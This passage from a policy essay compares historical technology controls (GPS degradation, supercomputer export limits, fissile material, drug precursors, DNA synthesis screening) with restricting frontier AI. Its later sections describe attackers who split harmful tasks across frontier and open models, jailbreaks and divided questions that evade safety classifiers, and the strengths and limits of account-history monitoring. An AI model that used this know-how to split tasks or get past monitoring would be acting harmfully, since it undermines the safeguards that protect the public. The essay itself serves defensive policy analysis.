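The Global Positioning System (GPS) used 24 American military satellites that broadcast precise time signals. A receiver uses the time each signal takes to arrive to work out its distance from that satellite, and calculates its position from those distances. In the 1990s the satellites sent one signal for everyone and a more accurate, encrypted one for the armed forces. The Defense Department also deliberately made the open signal less accurate, a practice called Selective Availability. Pace, Frost and colleagues explain in *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study by the research organisation RAND, that the department varied the satellites' clocks at random and broadcast false orbital data. Radio waves travel 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, so tiny timing errors produced large position errors.

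Civilians could remove most of this error with differential GPS, without breaking any encryption or knowing what the Defense Department had done to the clocks. A receiving station at a precisely surveyed spot calculates its true distance to each satellite and compares it with the distance that the signal implies. If the signal makes a satellite seem 60 metres too far away, it does almost the same to every other receiver in the area. The station broadcasts the error by radio, and nearby receivers subtract it from their own measurements.

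Corrections became less accurate further from the station and had to be frequent because the clock errors kept changing. Within those limits, they worked extremely well. The table combines figures from the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a separate study with the same main title, and RAND's short version, *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (1995).

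| Signal | Typical limit of error |
|---|---|
| Civilian, degraded | 100 metres |
| Civilian, not degraded | about 30 metres officially, 5 to 10 in tests |
| Military | 21 metres |
| Civilian, degraded, with corrections | 5 to 10 metres or less, and about 1 with the best services |

The official limits hold for 95% of readings. Corrections also removed much of the error that the signal would have had without deliberate degradation, so a civilian with a degraded signal and a nearby correction station could get a better position than a soldier with a military receiver alone. Companies already sold corrections in most populated parts of the world. The government was also paying to undo its own restriction, since the Federal Aviation Administration, the Coast Guard and the Army Corps of Engineers were planning correction networks that would together cover the whole United States.

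### The Pentagon's defence and the advice it received

The Defense Department argued that enemies would probably use the uncorrected civilian signal, because corrections took more effort and skill. It added that if an enemy did use corrections, American forces could find and destroy the stations or jam their broadcasts. The National Research Council replied that anyone able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also manage a correction station. Stations were cheap, took less than an hour to install and could transmit in ways that were hard to detect. A substitute for GPS was also nearing completion, Russia's GLONASS satellite system, which did not degrade its civilian signal. The council concluded that the strategy of relying on Selective Availability "will ultimately fail".

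Pace and colleagues were less worried about how enemies might use GPS. They found that the degraded signal already gave a hostile force most of the benefit, and that the extra accuracy mattered mainly against small targets. They also thought Selective Availability might have encouraged some users to turn to corrections, in which case the restriction helped create the market for the product that defeated it.

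The two studies disagreed about when the government should stop degrading the civilian signal. The National Research Council wanted it to stop immediately, keep the right to resume for three years, and then give up that right. Pace and colleagues advised keeping degradation as a military option until the United States had consulted other countries and shown that it could counter hostile use of GPS and its corrections. Both studies wanted the armed forces to be able to jam the civilian signal in a war zone while their own troops used the encrypted one. Many military receivers could not yet work under such jamming, because they needed the civilian signal to find the encrypted one.

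The government followed a course closer to RAND's. In *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), the White House said it intended to end Selective Availability within a decade. President Clinton ended it on May 1, 2000, and civilian error fell from 100 metres to between 10 and 20 metres. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), Assistant Defense Secretary Arthur Money said the timing had depended on proof that the United States could block GPS in a chosen region. The final test had taken place shortly before February.

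In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), Clinton cited threat assessments that ending the degradation would have "minimal impact on national security". He did not give differential GPS as the reason, but ending a restriction should have little effect on security if capable enemies can already get around it.

### How far GPS resembles a safeguarded AI model

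Selective Availability closely resembles safeguarded release. Everyone could use GPS, but the US government deliberately reduced its accuracy for civilians because it considered high accuracy dangerous, and cheap correction stations restored the accuracy. The stations were useless without the satellites, much as Llama 2 70B could rarely produce a working program with a hidden flaw until Claude 3 Opus wrote the program for it.

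Once corrections were common, the milder restriction, degrading the signal, achieved little against a capable enemy. The stricter one, jamming, still worked because a receiver with no signal has nothing to correct. Similarly, in the worked example in the second section, an open model that was good at the harmful part removed most of the benefit of refusals but little of the benefit of non-release. So a good complement weakens the case that safeguarded release is enough, and strengthens the case for keeping the model from attackers altogether.

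The armed forces could also confine jamming to a war zone without affecting civilians elsewhere, an advantage that non-release lacks. An AI company can similarly close one customer's account, but the customer may open another.

The comparison is too pessimistic about AI in other ways. A single correction worked for every use of GPS, from surveying to steering a missile. An open model has to do the harmful part of each new task, and it often fails. Even the best pair of models in the 2024 programming test failed more than half the time. Some tasks also have no harmless part worth sending to the frontier model, whereas every receiver could use the degraded signal.

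Differential GPS worked reliably because surveyors had measured the station's true position, so the operator could calculate the error exactly. An attacker who has been refused usually has no such reference for the missing part and depends on the open model's ability to supply it.

The satellites also could not detect who was receiving their signals. A frontier company receives every request and can at least look for suspicious patterns, even if a user who divides a task well leaves few of them.

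### The moving threshold for supercomputers

During the Cold War the United States controlled exports of powerful computers because they helped design nuclear weapons, break codes and detect submarines. Japan became a serious competitor in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the two countries agreed to control exports together. From 1991 they defined a supercomputer by a single measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government kept raising the threshold.

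| Date | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both |

The first two figures are the agreed definition of a supercomputer. The later ones are the thresholds above which exports to about 50 countries, including Russia and China, needed a licence. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, officials expected machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so they set the last threshold slightly higher.

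Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, proposed a more systematic way to choose a threshold. They argued that the control made sense only if some important military problems required a very fast computer, some country of concern had the skill to work on those problems, and the computers had features that made control possible.

Those features included a computer's size and power, the number of units produced, the number of manufacturers and sales channels, how easily a buyer could expand it into a larger machine, and how soon a faster product would replace it. A supercomputer that cost tens of millions of dollars and came from one of a few firms was fairly easy to track, but no government could track all the personal computers that manufacturers around the world sold by the million.

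On this reasoning, a useful threshold had to be above the power of the best computer a country of concern could get anyway, but below the power some important military task required. In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military tasks needed at least about 7,000 and another at least about 10,000, so a useful threshold could still be set.

But the range in which a threshold could be set was shrinking. They expected the lower limit to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The computing power needed for a given task did not rise in the same way, and better software tended to reduce it. Engineers could already do the design calculations for the F-22 fighter on a machine less powerful than a supercomputer. New and more demanding tasks could justify a higher threshold, but the government would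 no longer be able to deny anyone the computing needed for the older tasks.

The same reasoning applies when one AI model can substitute for another. Each cyberattack requires a certain level of skill, and open models eventually reach it. GLM-5.3, for example, nearly reached the level needed for Mythos Preview's exploits. By Goodman and colleagues' criteria, a hosted frontier model would be about as controllable as a supercomputer, while an open model would be even harder to control than a personal computer.

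### How ordinary computers became a supercomputer

Goodman and colleagues warned that the control might collapse if industry moved towards "uncontrollable building blocks" that users could combine into powerful systems. They only briefly discussed clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers joined by a network, and recommended further study. Clusters soon exceeded even their forecast.

By May 1999 a committee advising the Commerce Department had reported clusters of computers, built from readily available parts, rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold the government set the following year. One research centre in India, a country subject to the licence rules, had built a cluster. Joining the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost, and the software needed was widely available, some of it free on the internet. GAO concluded that controlling individual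 machines could not stop a country from building a stronger system out of machines that needed no licence.

Clusters could do somewhat less than their ratings suggested, because they lost time handing out work and exchanging results. The best clusters performed about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Staff had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software did automatically on a commercial supercomputer. That was less of an obstacle in countries with plenty of cheap skilled labour.

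GAO considered controls on the switches and cables that join computers, but the officials and industry representatives it consulted thought these parts were already too widely available. It instead recommended that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures the United States might need against countries that had gained computing power. Toner similarly advises preparing for the spread of AI abilities when controls can no longer prevent it.

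### Which calculations could not be divided?

Clusters work well on problems that can be split into independent pieces. In a search for the key to an encrypted message, each computer can try a different set of keys without waiting for the others. In other calculations, each step depends on the result of the one before. If a tenth of the work must run in sequence, even an unlimited number of computers cannot finish the whole job more than ten times as fast as one.

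Experts told GAO that clusters might be impractical for problems that could not be split into parallel parts, and for battlefield systems that needed answers very quickly. A Defense Department official was particularly concerned about traditional supercomputers from Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, which used specialised processors and moved data between processor and memory very fast. Industry experts estimated the total market for these machines at about 300 a year. A control could still work for the military problems that needed them, because there were few machines to watch and a cluster of cheap computers could not replace them.

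The President's report of August 2000 acknowledged that a small number of applications still needed traditional systems, but it did not identify them or say how many there were. In 1998, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer had already found the controls "much weaker than in the past" in a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They found many military applications, but few that were at once extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern and dependent on computers that the government could control.

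### Do many weak models add up to a strong one?

A cluster performs the same arithmetic as a supercomputer, so it reaches the same answer if the problem can be split among its machines and they have enough memory and time. But ten copies of a weak AI model may all make the same mistake.

Some AI tasks are like searching for a key, and on those tasks repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model, as in the second section. But more copies won't help if the model lacks a necessary skill. For example, the browser tests of July 2026 gave no evidence that more copies of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would have closed the gap with the leading closed models.

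Long tasks also resemble calculations that must run in sequence. A small difference in reliability at each step becomes a large one over the whole task. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one run out of ten, and the best closed models completed it in six or seven. If we assume for simplicity that every step was equally hard and that one failure ended a run, Kimi K3 succeeded at about 93% of steps and the closed models at nearly 99%.

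Extra attempts can make up for this if the attacker can check each step before starting the next. With three independent tries per step, a model that succeeds on 93% of tries would complete all 32 steps in about 99% of runs. This is the most favourable case for weak models, because it assumes they fail only by chance and that failures have no consequences.

The supercomputer case is therefore a good guide to tasks that an attacker can divide, repeat easily and check. It probably makes weak models look more dangerous than they are for tasks that need one difficult idea or a long chain of work that is hard to check along the way. It may also make open models look slower to catch up than they are, because developers can train them on a frontier model's answers, whereas buyers could not use a supercomputer to make ordinary computers faster.

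### Does export law consider complements?

Under the foreign availability test in US export law, the government normally loosens a control when buyers can get comparable goods elsewhere. The Commerce Department's general rules require that a non-American source be able to supply a controlled country with an item of comparable quality, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. The President can still keep the control for national security reasons.

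Foreign availability is a test for comparable substitutes. A GPS correction station would not have counted, because it was not comparable to a system of satellites. Nor would an open model that can do only the easy, harmful part of a task, because it is not comparable to a frontier model. Either could still defeat a restriction that left part of the better system open to everyone.

Official reports on a control could easily leave out how powerful substitutes made of several parts had become. A 1998 law required the President to justify to Congress each rise in the performance threshold for computer export controls, partly by reporting which computers of similar power other countries could supply. The reports of 2000 described the spread of clusters, which link several computers together, but based the new thresholds on individual machines and did not mention that clusters had already passed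 them. The term "high-performance computer" did not require this choice, since the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* uses it for clusters as well as single machines. GAO thought that reporting the clusters' performance would have revealed that the control was ineffective.

A better test for AI would at least compare a restricted model with the best system an attacker could build from open models and ordinary software. That would detect the AI equivalent of a computer cluster, but it would miss the gains from using a restricted model and an open model together. The directive of June 2026, for example, could have passed this test if no open system matched Fable 5, even if attackers could do much more with Fable 5 and an open model together than with either alone.

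Adding complements to the existing test would not be enough, because they often have the opposite effect on the case for a control. A substitute that becomes available abroad makes the control less effective and gives the government a reason to relax it, whereas a complement may make access to the restricted item more valuable to an attacker, as in the worked example. A regulator who treated the complement as evidence of foreign availability might lift the control just when it had become most useful.

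## When did controlling one essential ingredient work?

GPS users and cluster builders could buy everything they needed to get around restrictions. A control is more likely to work if attackers need something they can't easily buy, make or replace, because a government can then restrict that one ingredient and leave the rest of the technology alone. Governments have tried this with nuclear weapons, methamphetamine and synthetic DNA, with very different results.

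### Nuclear weapons and fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Nobody can mine either in usable form, so a country has to make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the used fuel, or enrich uranium in a plant with many specialised machines. Such plants are expensive, take years to build and are hard to hide for long. Few people have a lawful reason to want the material, so governments can treat an unexplained purchase as a warning. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can also measure the material in a plant and compare it with the plant's records.

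Knowledge of how to design a bomb is much harder to control. In 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far a newcomer could get without access to secrets. The laboratory hired three young physicists, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that they used only unclassified sources and produced a design for a "credible nuclear weapon" in three years. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop such a weapon.

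The physicists did not have to obtain any fissile material, so the experiment shows only that secrecy about design was already a weak barrier in the 1960s. Yet nuclear weapons have spread slowly since then. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

Control of fissile material only partly explains the limited spread of nuclear weapons. Many countries that could have made plutonium or enriched uranium decided not to build a bomb because they had signed a treaty against it or had a nuclear-armed ally. Terrorist groups had no such reasons to hold back, yet none is known to have built a nuclear weapon. The difficulty of getting fissile material is a more convincing explanation in their case.

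### How the Khan network evaded the control

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the names of firms that supplied the parts. Pakistan used both to enrich uranium for its own weapons. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

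Khan's network avoided the best-guarded part of the system by selling the means of making fissile material rather than the material itself. It bought from workshops and trading companies in several countries. Many parts had ordinary industrial uses, so a firm could fill an order without knowing what the finished machine was for. Western authorities eventually caught up with the network. In October 2003, they stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

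For well over a decade, buyers could get around the control by dividing their purchases among firms that each knew little. But they still had to assemble the machines, make them work and run them for years. Libya never got an enrichment plant working, and Iran took almost 20 years from its first purchases to operate one on any scale. North Korea used plutonium from its own reactor for its first test, in 2006. Even with the designs and parts, the buyers faced a long and visible industrial project, which gave other governments time to respond.

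Someone who steals a frontier model's weights has much less left to do. The thief can rent enough computing power to run the model from many companies and doesn't have to build an industry first.

### Methamphetamine and its suppliers

A drug precursor is a chemical that producers turn into a drug. In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration closed two companies thought to have supplied more than half of the precursors that methamphetamine producers used nationwide. In *The War on Drugs*, the economists Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) used the closures to measure what happens when a government suddenly cuts off an essential ingredient.

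Researchers tracked the drug's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, arrests, and arrestees' drug tests before and after the closures. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* noted that much of the evidence came from California. The sudden start made the effect fairly easy to see, because few other causes could have changed all these measures at once. The later recovery is harder to interpret because the closures affected a national market, so there was no unaffected market to show what would have happened without them.

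| Measure | Change after the closures | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Price | tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | fell from 90% to 20% | about 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | fell 50% | about 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | fell 35% | about 18 months |
| Felony arrests for methamphetamine | fell 50% | about 18 months |

The share of arrested people who had used methamphetamine also fell by 55%. The control temporarily achieved much of what the government wanted. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then rose steadily back to normal over 18 months, the closures prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially, even while the drug was scarce.

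The market recovered because the ingredient had other sources. Legitimate manufacturers used the same kinds of chemicals in common cold medicines, and no government could track every packet the way it can track a store of plutonium. American states later limited sales of these medicines. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) compared states with and without limits, which was possible because states introduced them at different times. They found that the limits reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but found no evidence that people consumed less of the drug.

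A likely explanation is that the limits mainly closed small laboratories, while large producers, many of them in Mexico, kept the market supplied. A control can therefore stop many offenders without reducing the harm much. Similarly, a frontier company could block thousands of unskilled attackers but do little to reduce the harm if a few capable ones find another model.

The methamphetamine shortage directly kept some people out of hospital every month it lasted, whereas withholding Claude Mythos Preview helped mainly to the extent that defenders used the extra months.

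### Why synthetic DNA is a chokepoint

Researchers can order DNA online from companies that make whatever sequence they request. This saves a lot of laboratory work in developing vaccines and treatments, but it could also let somebody get the genetic material of a dangerous virus without having a sample of the virus.

A supplier that screens its orders checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, the supplier should ask whether the customer has a legitimate use for the sequence, and refuse and report the order if the answer is unconvincing.

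*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to stop a biological attack. Its contributors compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of control. Almost every way of engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic needs synthetic DNA, and a DNA order reveals more about a customer's purpose than a pipette purchase does. Gene-length DNA also has only about 200 suppliers worldwide, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

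The contributors work for Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field, so they have a stake in the field being seen as important. They acknowledge that live pathogens are a comparably important chokepoint, since someone who already has a pathogen doesn't need to build it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University similarly says that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without ordering DNA made from scratch.

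The argument for guarding DNA gets stronger as AI models improve at the other parts of the work. In a trial that Sentinel Bio helped to fund, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Those with access to language models from mid-2025 did not do substantially better on the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but they did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. If better models eventually help with the full set too, lack of skill will stop fewer people, so controlling DNA will matter more.

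### Orders divided among suppliers

An attacker may split an order for a dangerous sequence among several companies so that none receives the whole order. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the Harvard biologist George Church foresaw this in 2004. He proposed a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious orders and look for related ones at other suppliers. More than 20 years later, IFP says efforts to build one for the whole industry are still at an early stage.

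Part of the problem is legal. US law strictly controls certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that, for viruses, the rules cover genetic material that can produce an infectious virus but not smaller sequences. The biologist Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told a Senate committee that anyone could therefore legally buy the DNA of the 1918 influenza virus in pieces. Esvelt (2024) contrasted this with how governments regulate fissile material and the blueprints for nuclear devices.

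Esvelt's group had tested the screening system with the knowledge of law enforcement. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, report that they ordered pieces of the 1918 virus or the toxin ricin from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Only one of the 36 asked for evidence that the work was authorised, and it asked only about the ricin, not the virus. The buyer also had no record of work in molecular biology, which customer checks should have caught. After police were due to have spoken to the firms, the researchers ordered again from eight American suppliers, and all eight shipped.

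The test could not distinguish a firm that missed a dangerous sequence from one that noticed it and shipped anyway, so the result does not mean that 36 suppliers had poor software. Several firms in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have screened orders voluntarily for years, said they had recognised the pieces but shipped them because each was legal and harmless by itself. They could not know what orders other firms had received. Some added that they would lose customers to less careful competitors if they demanded proof of authorisation for legal orders.

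The researchers did not make the virus, and turning DNA into an infectious virus takes further skill. According to IFP, people in the field fiercely debated the test's methods, but several unpublished studies, including one that IFP contributors worked on, also found current screening inadequate. Esvelt's group also had a stake in the debate, since MIT's Media Lab, where it works, launched one of the free screening systems that suppliers could adopt.

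### Why dividing an order does not have to work

IFP argues that screening can work even if some suppliers don't do it, as long as attackers can't tell which ones. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police find a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it.

The comparison has limits, because a professional car thief takes the same risk with every car, while an attacker may need to get the DNA only once. In IFP's own model, screening by 10% or 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly once more than 50% to 60% of suppliers screen. IFP's goal is for over 80% of suppliers to screen and for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

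Dividing an order among suppliers can make detection more likely, because each supplier has its own chance to notice. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, screening catches a dangerous piece 90% of the time, and the attacker picks suppliers at random. A single order gets through with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the attacker needs one piece from each of four suppliers, all four get through with probability 0.28⁴, or about 0.6%.

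This works only if suppliers can recognise the individual pieces and act when they do. If they recognise every piece but ship it because it's legal, the attacker's probability of success goes back to 100%. It also rises if the attacker can find out which suppliers don't screen. Changing the legal status of the pieces could therefore provide much of the protection, even before suppliers compare orders.

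Edison and colleagues propose that the US government add pieces of the most dangerous viruses to its list of controlled agents, that researchers register electronically before buying these pieces, and that a tracking system link orders across companies and borders. They offer some evidence that the law can change suppliers' behaviour. After France publicised its rules on pieces of dangerous sequences in 2024, more suppliers that served French researchers adopted screening tools, including some that had previously declined free ones.

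### The DNA rules in late 2026

The US government first issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010. A 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed it. From October 2026, it would also have asked suppliers to look for pieces that the same customer ordered over time, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. That would have caught someone who split an order over several days, but not necessarily someone who split it among several companies. In May 2025, before the framework had taken full effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

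The replacement came on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes its terms. Anyone with federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order above a minimum length with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the suppliers and the screening systems. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

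The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own lab. New machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. As Gronvall pointed out, machines already in use are a gap, because the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Esvelt welcomed the policy but told *Science* that someone could still order many short pieces from different suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the journal's report. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so short a time. Central reporting of flagged orders could help investigators connect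 them, but only if suppliers flag the pieces.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, deal with screening more broadly. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier selling to American or foreign customers, whoever pays for the research. In GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, the heads of major AI companies join scientists in asking for both requirements. Some suppliers also want a law, since it would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks.

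Other governments are also moving toward screening. The United Kingdom published guidance in 2024, New Zealand has introduced legislation, and the European Union is considering a Biotech Act that would legally require screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. IFP's contributors spoke to one German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool for this reason.

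### How closely DNA orders resemble AI requests

Splitting a DNA order among several companies is the closest of these historical examples to splitting a task among AI models. In both cases, each company receives a request that looks acceptable, and only the customer knows how the results fit together.

A piece of a dangerous virus still carries evidence of where it came from, and good software can often match it to a list. But when an attacker asks a frontier model for an ordinary program and plans to add a flaw later, the request may contain nothing that connects it with the flaw. Having more companies inspect such requests would not produce the fall from 28% to 0.6%, because each company would have almost nothing to find.

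DNA suppliers could also, in principle, all share their records. But when an attacker does the harmful part with an open model on a private computer, no supplier has a record of it. The nearest equivalent in biology is a benchtop DNA synthesizer, but a manufacturer can build one that refuses unauthorised jobs. The developer of an open model can try to do the same, but users can remove the refusals.

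DNA control works the same way whether an attacker got advice from a frontier model, an open model, both or neither, because the attacker still needs the DNA. Most cyberattacks have no physical ingredient that a government could guard in this way.

### The cases side by side

The table compares these three ingredients with GPS signals and supercomputers, which the United States also tried to control, and with model access and model weights, the two things AI developers can withhold.

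| Ingredient | Scarce and physical? | Can people copy it? | Do weaker parts add up to it? | Can anyone see purchases? | How long did control hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes | No | Small amounts add up, but nothing else replaces them | Usually, though the Khan network hid purchases of equipment | Since 1945 against terrorists, as far as anyone knows; nine countries have the bomb |
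| Methamphetamine precursors | Physical, but with many sources | No, but factories can make more | Yes, small purchases add up | Large ones, yes; small ones, often not | 4 to 18 months after the 1995 closures |
| Synthetic DNA | Physical, but cheap | Yes, in a laboratory | Yes, pieces can form a whole | Each supplier sees only its own orders | No known attack, but 36 of 38 suppliers shipped in a test |
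| Accurate GPS signals | The satellites are; the signals aren't | No, but users could correct the civilian signal | Yes, with a correction station | No | Companies sold corrections by 1995, five years before the restriction ended |
| Supercomputers | Yes | Not easily | Yes, for work that divides well | Whole machines, yes; ordinary parts, no | Clusters had passed the threshold by 1999 |
| Frontier model access | It depends on scarce chips | Not the model, but others can train on its answers | Yes, for tasks that divide well | The developer sees requests to its own model | Just under five months for most of Mythos Preview's skill at exploits |
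| Frontier model weights | No, they are a file | Yes, perfectly | Sometimes, as with access | Not once the file is public or stolen | Until somebody publishes, steals or matches them |

The last column mixes different kinds of success. A nuclear control can stop terrorists but not a government, and an AI control can work for one skill but not another. The lack of a known DNA attack also doesn't prove that screening worked, because few people may have tried one.

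Analysts disagree most about whether AI belongs near the top of this table. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that governments should track the most powerful chips and secure model weights to keep advanced AI from terrorists, much as they restrict the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. Chips fit the comparison fairly well because they are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and a large purchase is hard to hide.

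Helen Toner objects that any given AI ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Fissile material has no close equivalent to this trend, because the amount a bomb needs depends on physics and has fallen far less. On her view, chip controls can delay the next dangerous ability but can't keep existing ones rare. The two positions are partly compatible, because Toner also values delay, but they differ on whether control can remain the main defence once an ability has become cheap to reach.

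There is a similar disagreement about access to hosted models. The US directive of June 2026 treated access to Anthropic's models as an export, like the shipment of a supercomputer. Joshua Saxe would rather sell that access widely and monitor how customers use it, which is closer to screening DNA orders. The table gives some support to both approaches. A government can stop a frontier company from serving a customer, as it can stop a shipment, and the company can also see customers' requests, while the seller of a computer can't see how it is later used. But because a frontier model's answers can help train a substitute for it, access controls may lose their effect faster than the history of physical ingredients suggests.

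## What can a frontier developer do about combinations?

A frontier developer can't see or stop what an attacker does with an open model on a private computer. It can act only on the part of the work that the attacker sends to the developer's servers, in requests that look ordinary. It can look for patterns in those requests, check who is sending them, exchange warnings with other companies, or answer fewer requests.

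### Judging an account by its whole history

A safeguard that checks one request at a time is poorly suited to catching someone who splits a task into pieces, because each piece may look harmless. Brown and colleagues measured what attackers gain from combining models and also tested whether a company could catch them by reviewing all of an account's requests together.

They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On single requests, an unmodified safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, scored 0.71 for jailbreaks but only 0.60 for the pieces of divided questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised those scores to 0.89 and 0.76, so divided questions were still harder to catch.

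The researchers then added a memory. For each user, the system scored up to 400 requests and kept the 30 most suspicious. A model read those 30 together and judged whether the user was harmful. When the trained Llama Guard was the judge, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging single requests but better at connecting several. The method uses fairly few resources, since it stores few requests and needs only one extra call to a model.

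The harmless users in this test were asking pieces of biology questions that frontier models answer without refusing. Attackers are harder to distinguish from these users than from people asking for a cooking recipe, so the system might do better across a company's whole customer base. But false alarms would hurt biologists most, and the test is a fair guide to how well the system would work for them. Brown and colleagues also found that determined users can still evade this kind of monitoring.

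### False alarms when attackers are rare

Suppose a company has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers. The company must choose how suspicious an account has to look before the company acts. The table shows three choices for detectors that score 0.71 and 0.86, assuming the suspicion scores of attackers and honest users follow bell curves of equal width.

| Honest users flagged | Attackers caught by the 0.71 detector | Attackers caught by the 0.86 detector |
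|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | 31 | 60 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 6 | 21 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 1 | 6 |

In the middle row, the better detector catches more than three times as many attackers as the other, but it still flags almost 500 honest users for each attacker it catches. If a company closed every flagged account, most of those accounts would belong to honest users.

A second check can clear honest users whom the first one flagged. In 2024 Anthropic described plans for a cheap model to scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one, with human reviewers for difficult cases. If the second check cleared 99% of the honest users in the middle row and kept 90% of the attackers, about 100 honest users and 19 attackers would remain, few enough for people to investigate. That estimate is optimistic, because a microbiologist who looked suspicious to the first model may well look suspicious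 to the second too. A second check also doesn't find the 79 attackers the first one missed.

In the second section's worked example, attackers who were caught achieved nothing. If an attacker's open model could do the hard part of a task 60% of the time, using the frontier model stopped being worthwhile once the company caught a third of attackers. The 0.86 detector could catch that many while flagging about 2.5% of honest users. If the open model could do the hard part only 10% of the time, the company would have to catch 89% of attackers, and the detector would flag about 38% of honest users. Monitoring of this quality might deter attackers who have a fairly good open model, but it would hardly deter those who need the frontier model most.

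Closing an account may also come too late. If a company closes one after 50 requests, the attacker still has the first 49 answers, which may be enough to finish the task with an open model.

Judging a user's history also requires the company to keep one, but some business customers pay for a service that stores nothing. OpenAI has previewed a system called Private Safety Processing to address this problem. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, it looks for patterns across related activity and returns limited warnings without revealing prompts or answers. This would let a company monitor customers whose records it can't read, but its investigators would have less evidence to judge whether a warning was false.

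### Checking who the customer is

Closing an account achieves little if its owner can open another. Suppose monitoring catches 21% of attackers, as in the middle row above. An attacker with one account goes undetected 79% of the time. With two unconnected accounts, each sufficient for the whole job, the chance that at least one goes undetected is about 96%. Identity checks make it harder to open another account, and they let a company link one person's activity across several accounts.

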